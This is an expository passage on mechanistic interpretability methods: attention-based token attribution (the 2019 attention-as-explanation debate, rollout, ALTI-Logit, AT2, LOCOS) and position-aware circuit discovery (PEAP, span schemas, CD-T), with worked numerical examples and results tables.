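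Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried attention masking as a substitute for deleting a reasoning step that takes less compute. Their main method, AttriCoT, actually deletes each sentence of the question and each reasoning step in turn, and records the average log-probability per token of every later step. It then fits a linear model for each later step. Since one run measures a deletion's effect on all later steps, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

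The cheap version runs the model once and saves the attention weights. To approximate the removal of a step $y$, it sets the weights on that step's tokens to zero in every head of one transformer layer and rescales the rest so that they again add up to 1:

$$\text{head}'_i = \sum_{j \notin y} \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{m \in y} a_{im}}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

In the one-layer "Rome is in" model, this formula gives exactly the effect of deleting "is". In a deep model, Wei and colleagues pass the new head outputs through the same layer's feed-forward network and then straight to the logits, skipping any later layers. They also tried training this shorter path on ten examples to imitate the results of real deletion.

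They tested the methods on school mathematics problems by deleting the highest-ranked 20% of earlier steps, one after another, and measuring the area under the curve of lost log-probability. A larger area is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable. "DS" marks models trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model.

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
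|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single deletions | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT, with random pairs added | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Thought Anchors | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Attention masked in one layer | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |
| The same, with a trained short path | 101.4 | 111.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 |

Thought Anchors, an earlier method, masks one sentence at a time and measures the change in the model's whole predicted distribution, not just in the probability of the text it wrote. Doubling the number of runs to include pairs of deletions barely improved AttriCoT. Wei and colleagues report the better of the two attention-masking versions at the best layer they found, but it still scored less than half as much as AttriCoT on three of the models and just over half as much on DS-Qwen-14B.

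The masking method misses much of the effect of deleting a step. Later steps were generated and processed with the removed step in context, so their keys and values still contain information from it. Layers before the masked one had also already attended to the step, and the short path omits how later layers would respond to the masking. The poor results are therefore evidence against this approximation, but they don't show how well masking a step in every layer would work.

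## Using attention weights to score tokens

A transformer computes attention weights every time it runs, so token scores based on them take almost no extra compute. The simplest method scores each token by the weight the final position gives it, averaged over all heads and layers. The one-layer "Rome is in" model from the first section has only two heads, so we can compare these averages with the scores calculated there.

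| Token | Average attention weight | Contribution to the "Italy" logit, weights frozen | Drop in the logit after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.53 |
| "is" | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.10 |
| "in" | 0.2 | 0.5 | – |

All three measures rank "Rome" first. But "is" and "in" get the same average weight, even though "is" lowers the logit and "in" raises it. Attention weights can't be negative, so they can't show that a token lowers a logit. They also don't measure what each head copies from the tokens it attends to.

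### The dispute of 2019

The debate over whether attention explains a model's decisions began with models that were not transformers. Most of these models used a recurrent network to process the text word by word and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and the model classified the text from the average.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the attention weights in such models agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with those from gradients and leave-one-out deletion. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement for film reviews was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. For one set of newsgroup posts, it was below 0.15 with both.

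Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network lowered the correlation between attention weights and gradients, because it can mix information from every word into every vector. A large weight on the vector for "waste" is then not necessarily a large weight on the word "waste". When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

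In their other experiment, they kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave the same output. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but weights that favoured "was" instead gave practically the same prediction. Such alternatives were easy to find for most datasets. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are decisive when the patient has the disease.

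Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. The results for single weights gave tentative support for attention as a measure of importance, but in many texts the two removals had almost the same effect, or neither changed the decision. Gradients often predicted the effect of removing a weight better than the weight's size did. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

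Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied mainly to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned along with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to one number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

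They backed this up with four experiments:

- They trained the models with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by less than 0.01. Attention did almost nothing there, so changing it could not show much about attention in general.
- They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied little on short film reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes.
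- They trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention. This was possible, but the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found for single texts.
- They gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently.

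The last experiment is good evidence that the original weights contain information about which words matter. It is weaker evidence that the alternative weights contain less, because on one medical task they worked as well as the originals. These results don't contradict those of Jain and Wallace, since a weight can be informative about a word without determining the output. Neither side tested how well attention predicts the effects of removing many words at once.

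### From positions back to tokens

The mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected in recurrent networks also happens in transformers. After the first layer, the residual stream at each position can contain information from every earlier token. A head in layer 20 that attends to the position of "Rome" receives information from the residual stream there after 19 layers of mixing. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) compared attention with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and found that attention correlated more strongly with these scores for the model's intermediate vectors than for the input tokens.

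Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLMs Explain't* when they tried to use attention maps to study relations between words. By the middle layers, the vector at a position no longer closely resembled the vector of its original token. The maps also still looked linguistically plausible after the researchers shuffled the token vectors or added noise to the attention scores. A plausible map is therefore weak evidence that a head has detected a relation between two words.

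Researchers have tried to repair attention scores in several steps, each of which adds something that the weights leave out. One step takes account of the value vectors. In the notation of the first section, a head at position $i$ receives the vector $a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ from position $j$, so we can score position $j$ by the length of this vector:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a comma and 0.1 to "Rome". If the comma's value vector has length 0.1 after the output projection and that of "Rome" has length 5, multiplying weight by length gives scores of 0.09 and 0.50. The comma gets most of the attention but contributes little to the head's output. Length has no sign, so this score can't distinguish a contribution that favours "Italy" from one that opposes it.

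Another step combines the layers. A method called rollout treats each vector as a weighted average of the vectors in the layer below:

$$x^l_i = \sum_j c^l_{ij}\, x^{l-1}_j, \qquad \sum_j c^l_{ij} = 1$$

The original version takes the shares $c^l_{ij}$ from attention weights, and later versions also use the value vectors. Let $C^l$ be the matrix of shares for layer $l$. Multiplying these matrices gives the share of each input token in each vector:

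$$M^l = C^l\, C^{l-1} \cdots C^1$$

As an invented example, take two layers and the text "Rome is in".

| | "Rome" | "is" | "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in position "Rome" after layer 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tokens in position "is" after layer 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Tokens in position "in" after layer 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Positions that "in" draws on in layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Tokens in position "in" after layer 2 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

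In layer 2, the final position takes only 0.2 from the position of "Rome", but the token "Rome" has a total share of 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.47. Most of that share, 0.27, comes through the other two positions.

Rollout describes how tokens mix in the final vector, regardless of which output is being explained. It would give "Rome" the same score of 0.47 for "Italy" and for "France".

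### Splitting the logit: ALTI-Logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, combined these repairs with the decomposition of the logit from the first section. Their method, ALTI-Logit, has two stages. It first calculates $\Delta^l_j$, the amount that the heads of layer $l$ add to the logit by reading from position $j$. It then divides each amount among the input tokens according to their shares in that position:

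$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_l \sum_j \Delta^l_j\, m^{l-1}_{js}$$

Here $m^{l-1}_{js}$, an entry of the matrix $M^{l-1}$, is token $s$'s share of the vector at position $j$ entering layer $l$. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a layer adds 10 to the logit of "time" from one position and 4 from another. The token "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, so its score from this layer is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

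These scores can be negative, and they refer to one particular output. We can subtract the scores for a competing word to find out which tokens favoured "has" over "have". But like CP-LRP, ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. It also doesn't divide the feed-forward networks' contributions among tokens, so the token scores add up to the logit only after we add those contributions separately.

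Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on sentences where a known earlier word determines the right continuation, such as "The report ... has", where the subject "report" requires "has". ALTI-Logit ranked the decisive words higher than gradient methods and token deletion did. A simpler version, which assumes that every position still represents its own token, did about as well overall. Tracking how information mixes across positions helped most with subject-verb agreement, where the two words can be far apart.

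*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* found a mistake in the agreement test, which always treated the first subject in the sentence as the decisive word, even when the verb agreed with a different one. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, so a method that always ranks it second gets 0.5. The table gives results on the corrected test, which has 29,000 sentences.

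| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The best method depends on the model family, and nobody has explained why. In the Llama-3.2-1B examples, ALTI-Logit also gave a lot of credit to the beginning-of-text token.

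This test shows whether a method finds the word that should matter grammatically. A model may use other cues, such as a "many" before the noun, and a method that reveals them scores lower. Deletion did worse than ALTI-Logit on Ferrando and colleagues' tests, even though it exactly measures the effect of removing a single word.

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

All these methods fix in advance how to combine the heads. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead learn the combination from the effects of removing tokens. They call their method AT2 (Attribution with Attention).

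Suppose we want to explain a generated sentence $Y$ by scoring parts of the preceding text, which may be tokens or whole sentences. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, AT2 adds up the attention to part $s$ and averages it over the tokens of $Y$:

$$A_{lh}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{t \in Y} \sum_{j \in s} a^{lh}_{tj}$$

The score is a weighted sum over all heads:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

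Each head has one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$, which is the same for every text. If all the coefficients are equal, as they are when training starts, AT2 reduces to average attention.

The coefficients come from the following procedure:

1. Take 2,000 prompts and let the model respond to each.
2. For each prompt, drop every token with probability 1/2 by blocking attention to it in all heads and layers. Record the probability $p$ of the original response, and do this 32 times with different random choices.
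3. Convert each probability to $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, as in ContextCite.
4. For each random choice, add up the scores of the tokens that remain. Adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the converted probabilities.

AT2 is therefore a linear surrogate whose weights come from attention, whereas ContextCite fits new weights for every text. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that the converted probability will fall by 2. The scores can still show which removal should do more damage.

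Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes through the model. A surrogate that uses 32 ablations per text reaches that total after 2,000 texts, and one that uses 256 reaches it after 250. AT2 is therefore a very good choice for a system that has to explain many responses, but a poor one for explaining only a few.

### How well AT2 works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two tasks. The first was to find the parts of a supplied text behind a response from Llama-3.1-8B or Phi-3.5-mini. For this they used news summaries and three sets of questions about articles, search results or several documents. The second was to find the reasoning steps behind the final answer of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. For this they used questions about short passages and opinion questions about global issues. They took 400 examples from each dataset and measured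 the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score.

AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradient norms on these measures. It did about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each text with many ablations (Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried between 32 and 256). Its advantage over average attention was especially clear on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. The weights of the individual heads evidently contained information that was lost in averaging.

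The coefficients also transferred well. Training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on examples from the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens worked for whole sentences. This makes the method more practical, because it doesn't need another 64,000 passes for each new task.

Once trained, AT2 scores tokens quickly. Some efficient implementations of attention don't store the attention weights, so AT2 has to recompute them. Even with this extra step, scoring in a test with Llama-3.1-8B took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass.

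Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. In one dataset, each question comes with several passages, of which only two are relevant. Keeping the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by a surrogate with 32 ablations. For this test, they had trained AT2 on the same dataset.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two limits of using attention to score tokens. AT2 doesn't account for interactions between tokens in the text, so it can't capture how removing one sentence can make another more important. Attention also contributes to the model's whole predicted distribution. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to tokens relevant to both words, although the response contains only one of them.

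The result also depends on what the coefficients are trained to predict. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network on attention weights from the last layer of BERT to predict which words people would mark as justifying a label. After training on two tasks, the network matched human annotations on a third task better than 13 other methods. On hate speech, its F1 score was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the next best method. But most of those methods are meant to describe the model, and none of them had been trained on annotations. People may also mark a word that has no effect on BERT's output. AT2's scores are a better guide to the model's behaviour because AT2 is trained on measured changes in the model's output.

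### What the coefficients mean

AT2 relies on differences in what attention heads attend to. Given a football report, Phi-3.5-mini wrote that a kicker had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 of layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while head 22 of layer 6 attended to seemingly unrelated words. A useful method should give more weight to heads like the first one. In Phi-3.5-mini, AT2's largest coefficients were mostly for heads in the middle layers, but in the other two models they were spread more evenly across layers.

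AT2's success shows that some heads' attention predicts the effect of removing tokens, and that the relationship holds across many texts. It doesn't show that those heads cause the output, because training removes only tokens and so provides no direct evidence about what would happen if a head were removed.

The "Rome is in" model shows how far apart the two can be. The linear surrogate in the first section gave "Rome" a score of 3.47 and "is" a score of −1.17. Two coefficients are enough to reproduce these scores exactly from the attention weights of heads A and B:

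$$0.7\,\theta_A + 0.5\,\theta_B = 3.47 \qquad\qquad 0.1\,\theta_A + 0.3\,\theta_B = -1.17$$

The solution is $\theta_A \approx 10.2$ and $\theta_B \approx -7.3$. Head B gets a large negative coefficient because it attends more than head A does to "is", a token that lowers the logit for "Italy". Yet head B itself raises that logit, since zeroing the head lowers it by 0.8. Fitting the coefficients to thousands of texts should make such extreme values less likely, but the procedure doesn't require a coefficient to reflect the head's own effect.

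AT2 also has trouble separating heads with similar attention. If two heads always attend to the same tokens, AT2 can give the whole coefficient to either one, or split it between them, without changing any token's score, even if only one of them affects the answer. Some methods in the next section add evidence about each head's effect by weighting its attention by its measured patching effect.

### Heads that read the answer and heads that write it

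In a typical test of how models handle long texts, the researcher hides a sentence, called the needle, in thousands of words of unrelated text and asks the model a question about it. Wu and colleagues (2025) used this test to identify retrieval heads, which fetch information from the text. They credit a head at each step of the response where the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the token the model writes.

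This criterion works for literal copying but misses heads that respond to meaning. Suppose the needle places a character called Yuki near the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who has been to France. A head can read from the position of "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit for "Yuki" if earlier layers have already brought the name to that position. The head gets no credit because the token it attends to doesn't match the token the model writes.

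Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, developed a method for finding such heads. It is called LOCOS, short for logit-contribution scoring. For each head and position $j$, LOCOS calculates $\phi_j$, the direct contribution to the logit of the answer token. This is the quantity $c_{h,j}$ from the first section, taken at the step where the model writes the answer. Gema and colleagues illustrate it with two invented heads that both read from "Eiffel Tower":

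| | Attention weight | Contribution to "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | 0.0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | 1.3 |

Attention ranks A first, but only B helps to write the answer.

LOCOS then compares the needle with the rest of the text. Let the needle have $n$ tokens and the whole text $N$. The head's score is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

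averaged over correct answers to many questions. In another invented example, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 to the logit and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 between them. An average stretch of 12 tokens outside the needle therefore contributes 0.23, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The comparison removes the effect of heads that raise the answer's logit equally from everywhere in the text.

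Each $\phi_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ multiplied by what the head would add to the answer's logit if that weight were 1. If this second factor is positive and the same at every position, attention alone is enough, because LOCOS then measures only how much more attention the needle gets than the rest of the text. But the factor usually differs between positions. Even a head that only copies words raises the logit for "Yuki" mainly when it attends to positions that hold "Yuki".

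### Testing the LOCOS heads

Gema and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions that require more than copying. They replaced each chosen head's query vectors with that head's average query, so the head no longer selected positions based on the text. The results below are for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads changed. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the model's response and the right answer.

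| Heads chosen by | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads changed | 0.401 |
| Wu and colleagues' criterion, on questions about meaning | 0.337 |
| Wu and colleagues' criterion, on literal copying | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Changing the same number of random heads had little effect. Changing the LOCOS heads also brought ROUGE-L close to zero in four of the other five models, and to about 0.1 in the fifth. Recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed near normal, so the changes hadn't just broken the models. Changing the LOCOS heads also impaired literal copying in five of the six models, so these heads were not specific to questions about meaning.

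The fourth row of the table is the fairest test of whether it matters what a head writes, because it makes the same comparison as LOCOS but uses attention weights instead of logit contributions. On Qwen3-8B, about half of LOCOS's advantage over the better version of the older criterion came from that comparison alone. Adding the contribution to the logit helped clearly on three models and made little difference on two. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-based version did better. Changing the top 20 heads it selected lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Considering what heads write therefore makes selecting them more reliable, but attention to the right place is already a strong clue.

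The test could be called circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit and the test then interferes with them. To address this, Gema and colleagues interfered with the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit mainly from outside the needle. This had no more effect than interfering with random heads. But a head also gets a negative score if it lowers the answer's logit when it reads the needle, and interfering with such a head should help the model. The control is therefore less clear than one limited to heads that raise the logit.

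On two other tests that require combining facts from long texts, the results depended on the model. In Qwen3-8B, changing the LOCOS heads cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on one test and from 0.62 to 0.20 on the other. Across six models and both tests, changing the LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in 6 of 12 comparisons. On one of the tests, changing the heads chosen by the older criterion caused a larger drop in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

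LOCOS measures only direct effects, so it misses a head whose output helps after a later head or feed-forward network has transformed it. Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with activation patching of single heads, which also captures indirect effects. The two methods shared only 2 of their top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. In the Gemma model, LOCOS gave high scores to several heads in the first layer that patching didn't pick out. Later layers may cancel what those heads write, or other heads may make up for the loss of any one of them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, so Gema and colleagues claim only that the LOCOS heads are important as a group.

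## Scoring a head at a particular token position

A head's score usually covers its output at every position, and a token's score combines the effects of every head. A more specific score covers one head at one position. On the prompt about Mary and John, a head may detect the repeated name at the second "John" and do nothing useful at other positions.

We can divide this unit further into the head's connections to individual source tokens. The cells in the "Rome is in" table from the first section score these connections with the attention weights held fixed. Head B's cell for "is" is −0.3, but blocking head B's attention to "is" raises the "Italy" logit by 0.77, because the softmax redistributes the freed weight. So even when we score a single connection, we need to specify the intervention.

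GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a 15-token prompt gives 2,160 head-position pairs. In each head, a position can attend to itself and every earlier position, which gives 17,280 connections between a source and a destination across all heads.

### Separate scores for queries, keys and values

Edge attribution patching (EAP) only scores connections between components at the same position, so it can't score the connections inside a head that carry information between positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) add these connections in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* with a method called position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which also keeps a separate score for every edge at every position.

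For a head at position $t$ reading from position $s$, PEAP replaces one ingredient at a time with its value from a contrasting prompt:

- **Value:** replace $v_s$ and keep the attention weights.
- **Key:** replace $k_s$ and recompute the softmax.
- **Query:** replace $q_t$, but only where the head compares it with $k_s$, and recompute the softmax.

Each replacement gives a new head output $z_t^*$. With $M$ as the logit difference, the score is

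$$(z_t^* - z_t) \cdot \nabla_{z_t} M$$

The change in the head's output is computed exactly, and the gradient is used only to estimate how that change affects the rest of the model. Saturation of the head's own softmax therefore can't make an important key look unimportant, as it can in ordinary attribution patching.

In an invented example, a head at the final position attends to "Mary" and "John" with scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying the value at each token by the gradient gives 3 for "Mary" and −3 for "John". The head's contribution is 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 3 = 2.28.

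| Replaced | Effect inside the head | New contribution | PEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at "Mary" | Its worth falls from 3 to 0 | −0.36 | −2.64 |
| Key at "Mary" | Its attention score falls from 2 to 0 | 0.00 | −2.28 |
| Query, compared with "Mary" only | The attention score for "Mary" falls from 2 to 1 | 1.39 | −0.90 |

The value score measures the effect of what the head copies, and the other two measure the effect of where it attends. The scores are not additive, since replacing both the key and the value changes the contribution by −3.78, while the separate key and value scores sum to −4.93.

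### Cancellation and overestimation

Most automatic methods sum an edge's scores over all positions before ranking it, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still does. Haklay and colleagues identify two problems with summing the scores this way, which three invented edges can illustrate.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
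| Edge A | 10 | −9 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Edge B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Edge C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Edge A has the largest effect at any single position, but its positive and negative scores cancel, so it ranks last. Edge B ranks first because its weak effects at every position add up to more than edge C's strong effect at one position.

To measure cancellation on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges by two methods. The first summed each edge's signed scores over positions, then summed the absolute values of those totals over examples. The second summed the absolute values of the scores over both positions and examples. To measure overestimation, they compared the second ranking with one based on each edge's largest absolute score at any position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data.

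| Edges compared | Differ because of cancellation | Control | Differ because of overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Sampling noise therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement. The comparison doesn't show which ranking is right, because that depends on the question being asked. The signed sum is a first-order estimate of the effect of patching an edge at all positions at once, so it suits an engineer who wants to remove the edge entirely. It is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the edge took part in the decision.

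*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured cancellation in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as they continued a repeated sequence of tokens. Adding signed scores over positions lost 7 to 13% of the total absolute score. Between 64 and 74% of that total was at the final position, which limited how much the other positions could cancel. The 7 to 13% loss can't be compared directly with the 17.1% above, which counts edges that enter or leave a ranking.

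### Schemas for texts of different lengths

Averaging a position's score over many prompts makes sense only if the position has the same role in all of them. "The war lasted from" and "The Black Plague lasted from" are already out of step by the third word. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, an ordered list of spans that every prompt contains. For the IOI task, a schema written by people divides a prompt like this:

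| Span | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Prefix | When |
| Indirect object | Mary |
| Conjunction | and |
| Subject | John |
| Token after the subject | went |
| First action | to the store, |
| Repeated subject | John |
| Second action | gave a drink |
| Final token | to |

The method scores edges between individual tokens, adds up the scores of all token edges that connect the same two spans, and averages over $D$ prompts:

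$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $f_x(e)$ is the set of token edges in prompt $x$ that correspond to the span edge $e$. To test a circuit, the researchers map its span edges back to the tokens of each prompt. Because the formula adds signed scores, they can still cancel within a long span or between prompts.

A language model can also write the schema. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose spans from 15 sample prompts and then apply them to the rest. In one version, they also told it which tokens had a high gradient-times-input score in the model under study. On the task of completing years, these scores helped Claude separate the century from the last two digits of the starting year, as the human schema does, instead of putting all four digits in one span. This split is useful because only the last two digits determine which answers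 are valid.

The automatic procedure is not fully reliable. Haklay and colleagues ran it three times for each task and used the run with the most valid divisions. In these runs, 92 to 100% of the prompts had valid divisions, but in one discarded run only 48% did.

### Smaller circuits for the same behaviour

PEAP builds a circuit backwards from the output at the final position. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into components already in the circuit. Finally, it removes components with no path from the input.

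Haklay and colleagues measured how often a circuit's most likely next token matched the full model's. They tested GPT-2 small on the year and IOI tasks, and Llama-3-8B on the IOI task and on sentences where gender stereotypes can mislead the model about whom a pronoun refers to. Circuits that distinguished token positions needed far fewer edges to reach high agreement with the full model than circuits that didn't, by orders of magnitude on the year task. Schemas written with the help of token scores did about as well as schemas written by humans.

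Part of the saving comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit without positions has to keep each edge at every token position, including those where the edge does nothing. Still, the results show that most of those copies are unnecessary, which you can't see from a score for the whole head.

On the pronoun task, Haklay and colleagues chose prompts where Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped wrong answer. Small circuits often gave the right answer, and the bias returned as the circuits grew. This was especially clear in circuits that specify token positions. A small circuit can therefore contain components that matter and still fail to reproduce the full model's decision.

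PEAP also works on larger models. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters that rated texts from 1 to 5. They started from a corrupted prompt and restored the highest-scoring edges. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. On one task, five edges were enough for Gemma-3-27B, mostly in late layers. But as in the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring late edges doesn't show that the earlier ones are unnecessary.

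### Contextual decomposition

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, score heads without patching or gradients. Their method, CD-T, splits a head's output into a relevant part $\beta$ and an irrelevant part $\gamma$. The irrelevant part is the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and the relevant part is the difference from that average:

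$$\beta = z - \bar{z}, \qquad \gamma = \bar{z}$$

CD-T then carries both parts through the later layers. The unit can be a head's output at all positions or at just one. In a later attention head, the relevant parts of the queries, keys and values produce a relevant output:

$$\beta_{\text{out}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\beta_q \cdot \beta_k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \beta_v$$

Everything else in that head's output goes into $\gamma$, so the two parts always add up to the real activation. Hsu and colleagues describe the method as free of approximations, which is true of the total, but the split between the two parts depends on the rule. Suppose a later head gives a weight of 0.9 to one of two positions, and the relevant part affects only the value there, not the queries or keys. The relevant parts of both attention scores are then zero, and the softmax of two zeros is 0.5 and 0.5, so the rule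 counts only 0.5 times the relevant value as relevant output. With the attention weights held fixed, removing the relevant value would change the output by 0.9 times that value.

To find a circuit, CD-T scores every head by its contribution to the output and keeps the few with the highest scores. It then looks for the earlier heads that contribute most to those, and repeats. When the target is a head rather than the output, the score is the size of $\beta$ divided by the size of $\gamma$. This score has no sign, so a head that makes the right answer less likely can still score highly.

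Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on the IOI and year tasks in GPT-2 small, and on completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. They compared it with EAP and with ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect.

- **Agreement with circuits found by hand:** CD-T had an average ROC AUC of 97%, which means that a head from the hand-made circuit outranked a head from outside it 97% of the time. EAP did slightly worse on two tasks, and ACDC did no better on any.
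- **Speed:** CD-T and EAP took seconds, while ACDC often took hours.
- **Faithfulness:** CD-T matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks, but the hand-made circuits did better than both at the same size.

The first two comparisons used scores for whole heads, so they don't show that adding positions improves accuracy. The best CD-T circuit for the IOI task did use positions, and contained only 0.4% of all head-position pairs. But the best circuits for the other two tasks used whole heads (5.5% and 31.3% of the total), so scoring heads by position is not always better.

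Scoring heads by position makes the IOI circuit easier to understand. At the final token, Hsu and colleagues used CD-T to find heads that promote or suppress names. At the second "John", they found heads that detect the repetition, and at the token after the first "John", a head that records the preceding token. They used earlier work on this circuit to decide where to look, so the results confirm a known account more than they provide an independent discovery.

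### A token score built from head effects

Patching a head at the final position shows how much its output matters there, but not which source tokens were responsible. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines patching with attention to identify those tokens.

The model receives 29 numbers whose differences begin to repeat partway through. In one sequence, the last two numbers are 444 and 450, a rise of 6. An earlier rise of 6 led to 417, and the next number was 409, a fall of 8. The right continuation is therefore 450 − 8 = 442. No number appears twice, so the model can't solve the task by copying.

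The contrasting prompt repeats the number 100, and the target is 100 plus the difference from the original sequence, here 92. For each head, Chowdhury and colleagues patched the output at the final position from the original run into the contrasting run. Let $\lambda_n$ be the resulting rise in the target's probability on sequence $n$. The score for the token at position $t$ is

$$TI_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, a_{n,t}\, \lVert v_{n,t} \rVert$$

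where $a_{n,t}$ is the head's attention weight on the token and $\lVert v_{n,t} \rVert$ is the length of its value vector. Over 100 sequences that the model had completed correctly, five positions scored highest.

| Position | Number in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 450 | Last number |
| 33 | 436 | Point after which the differences repeat |
| 27 | 409 | Carries the difference to add |
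| 55 | 444 | Second-to-last number |
| 25 | 417 | Earlier match for the last difference |

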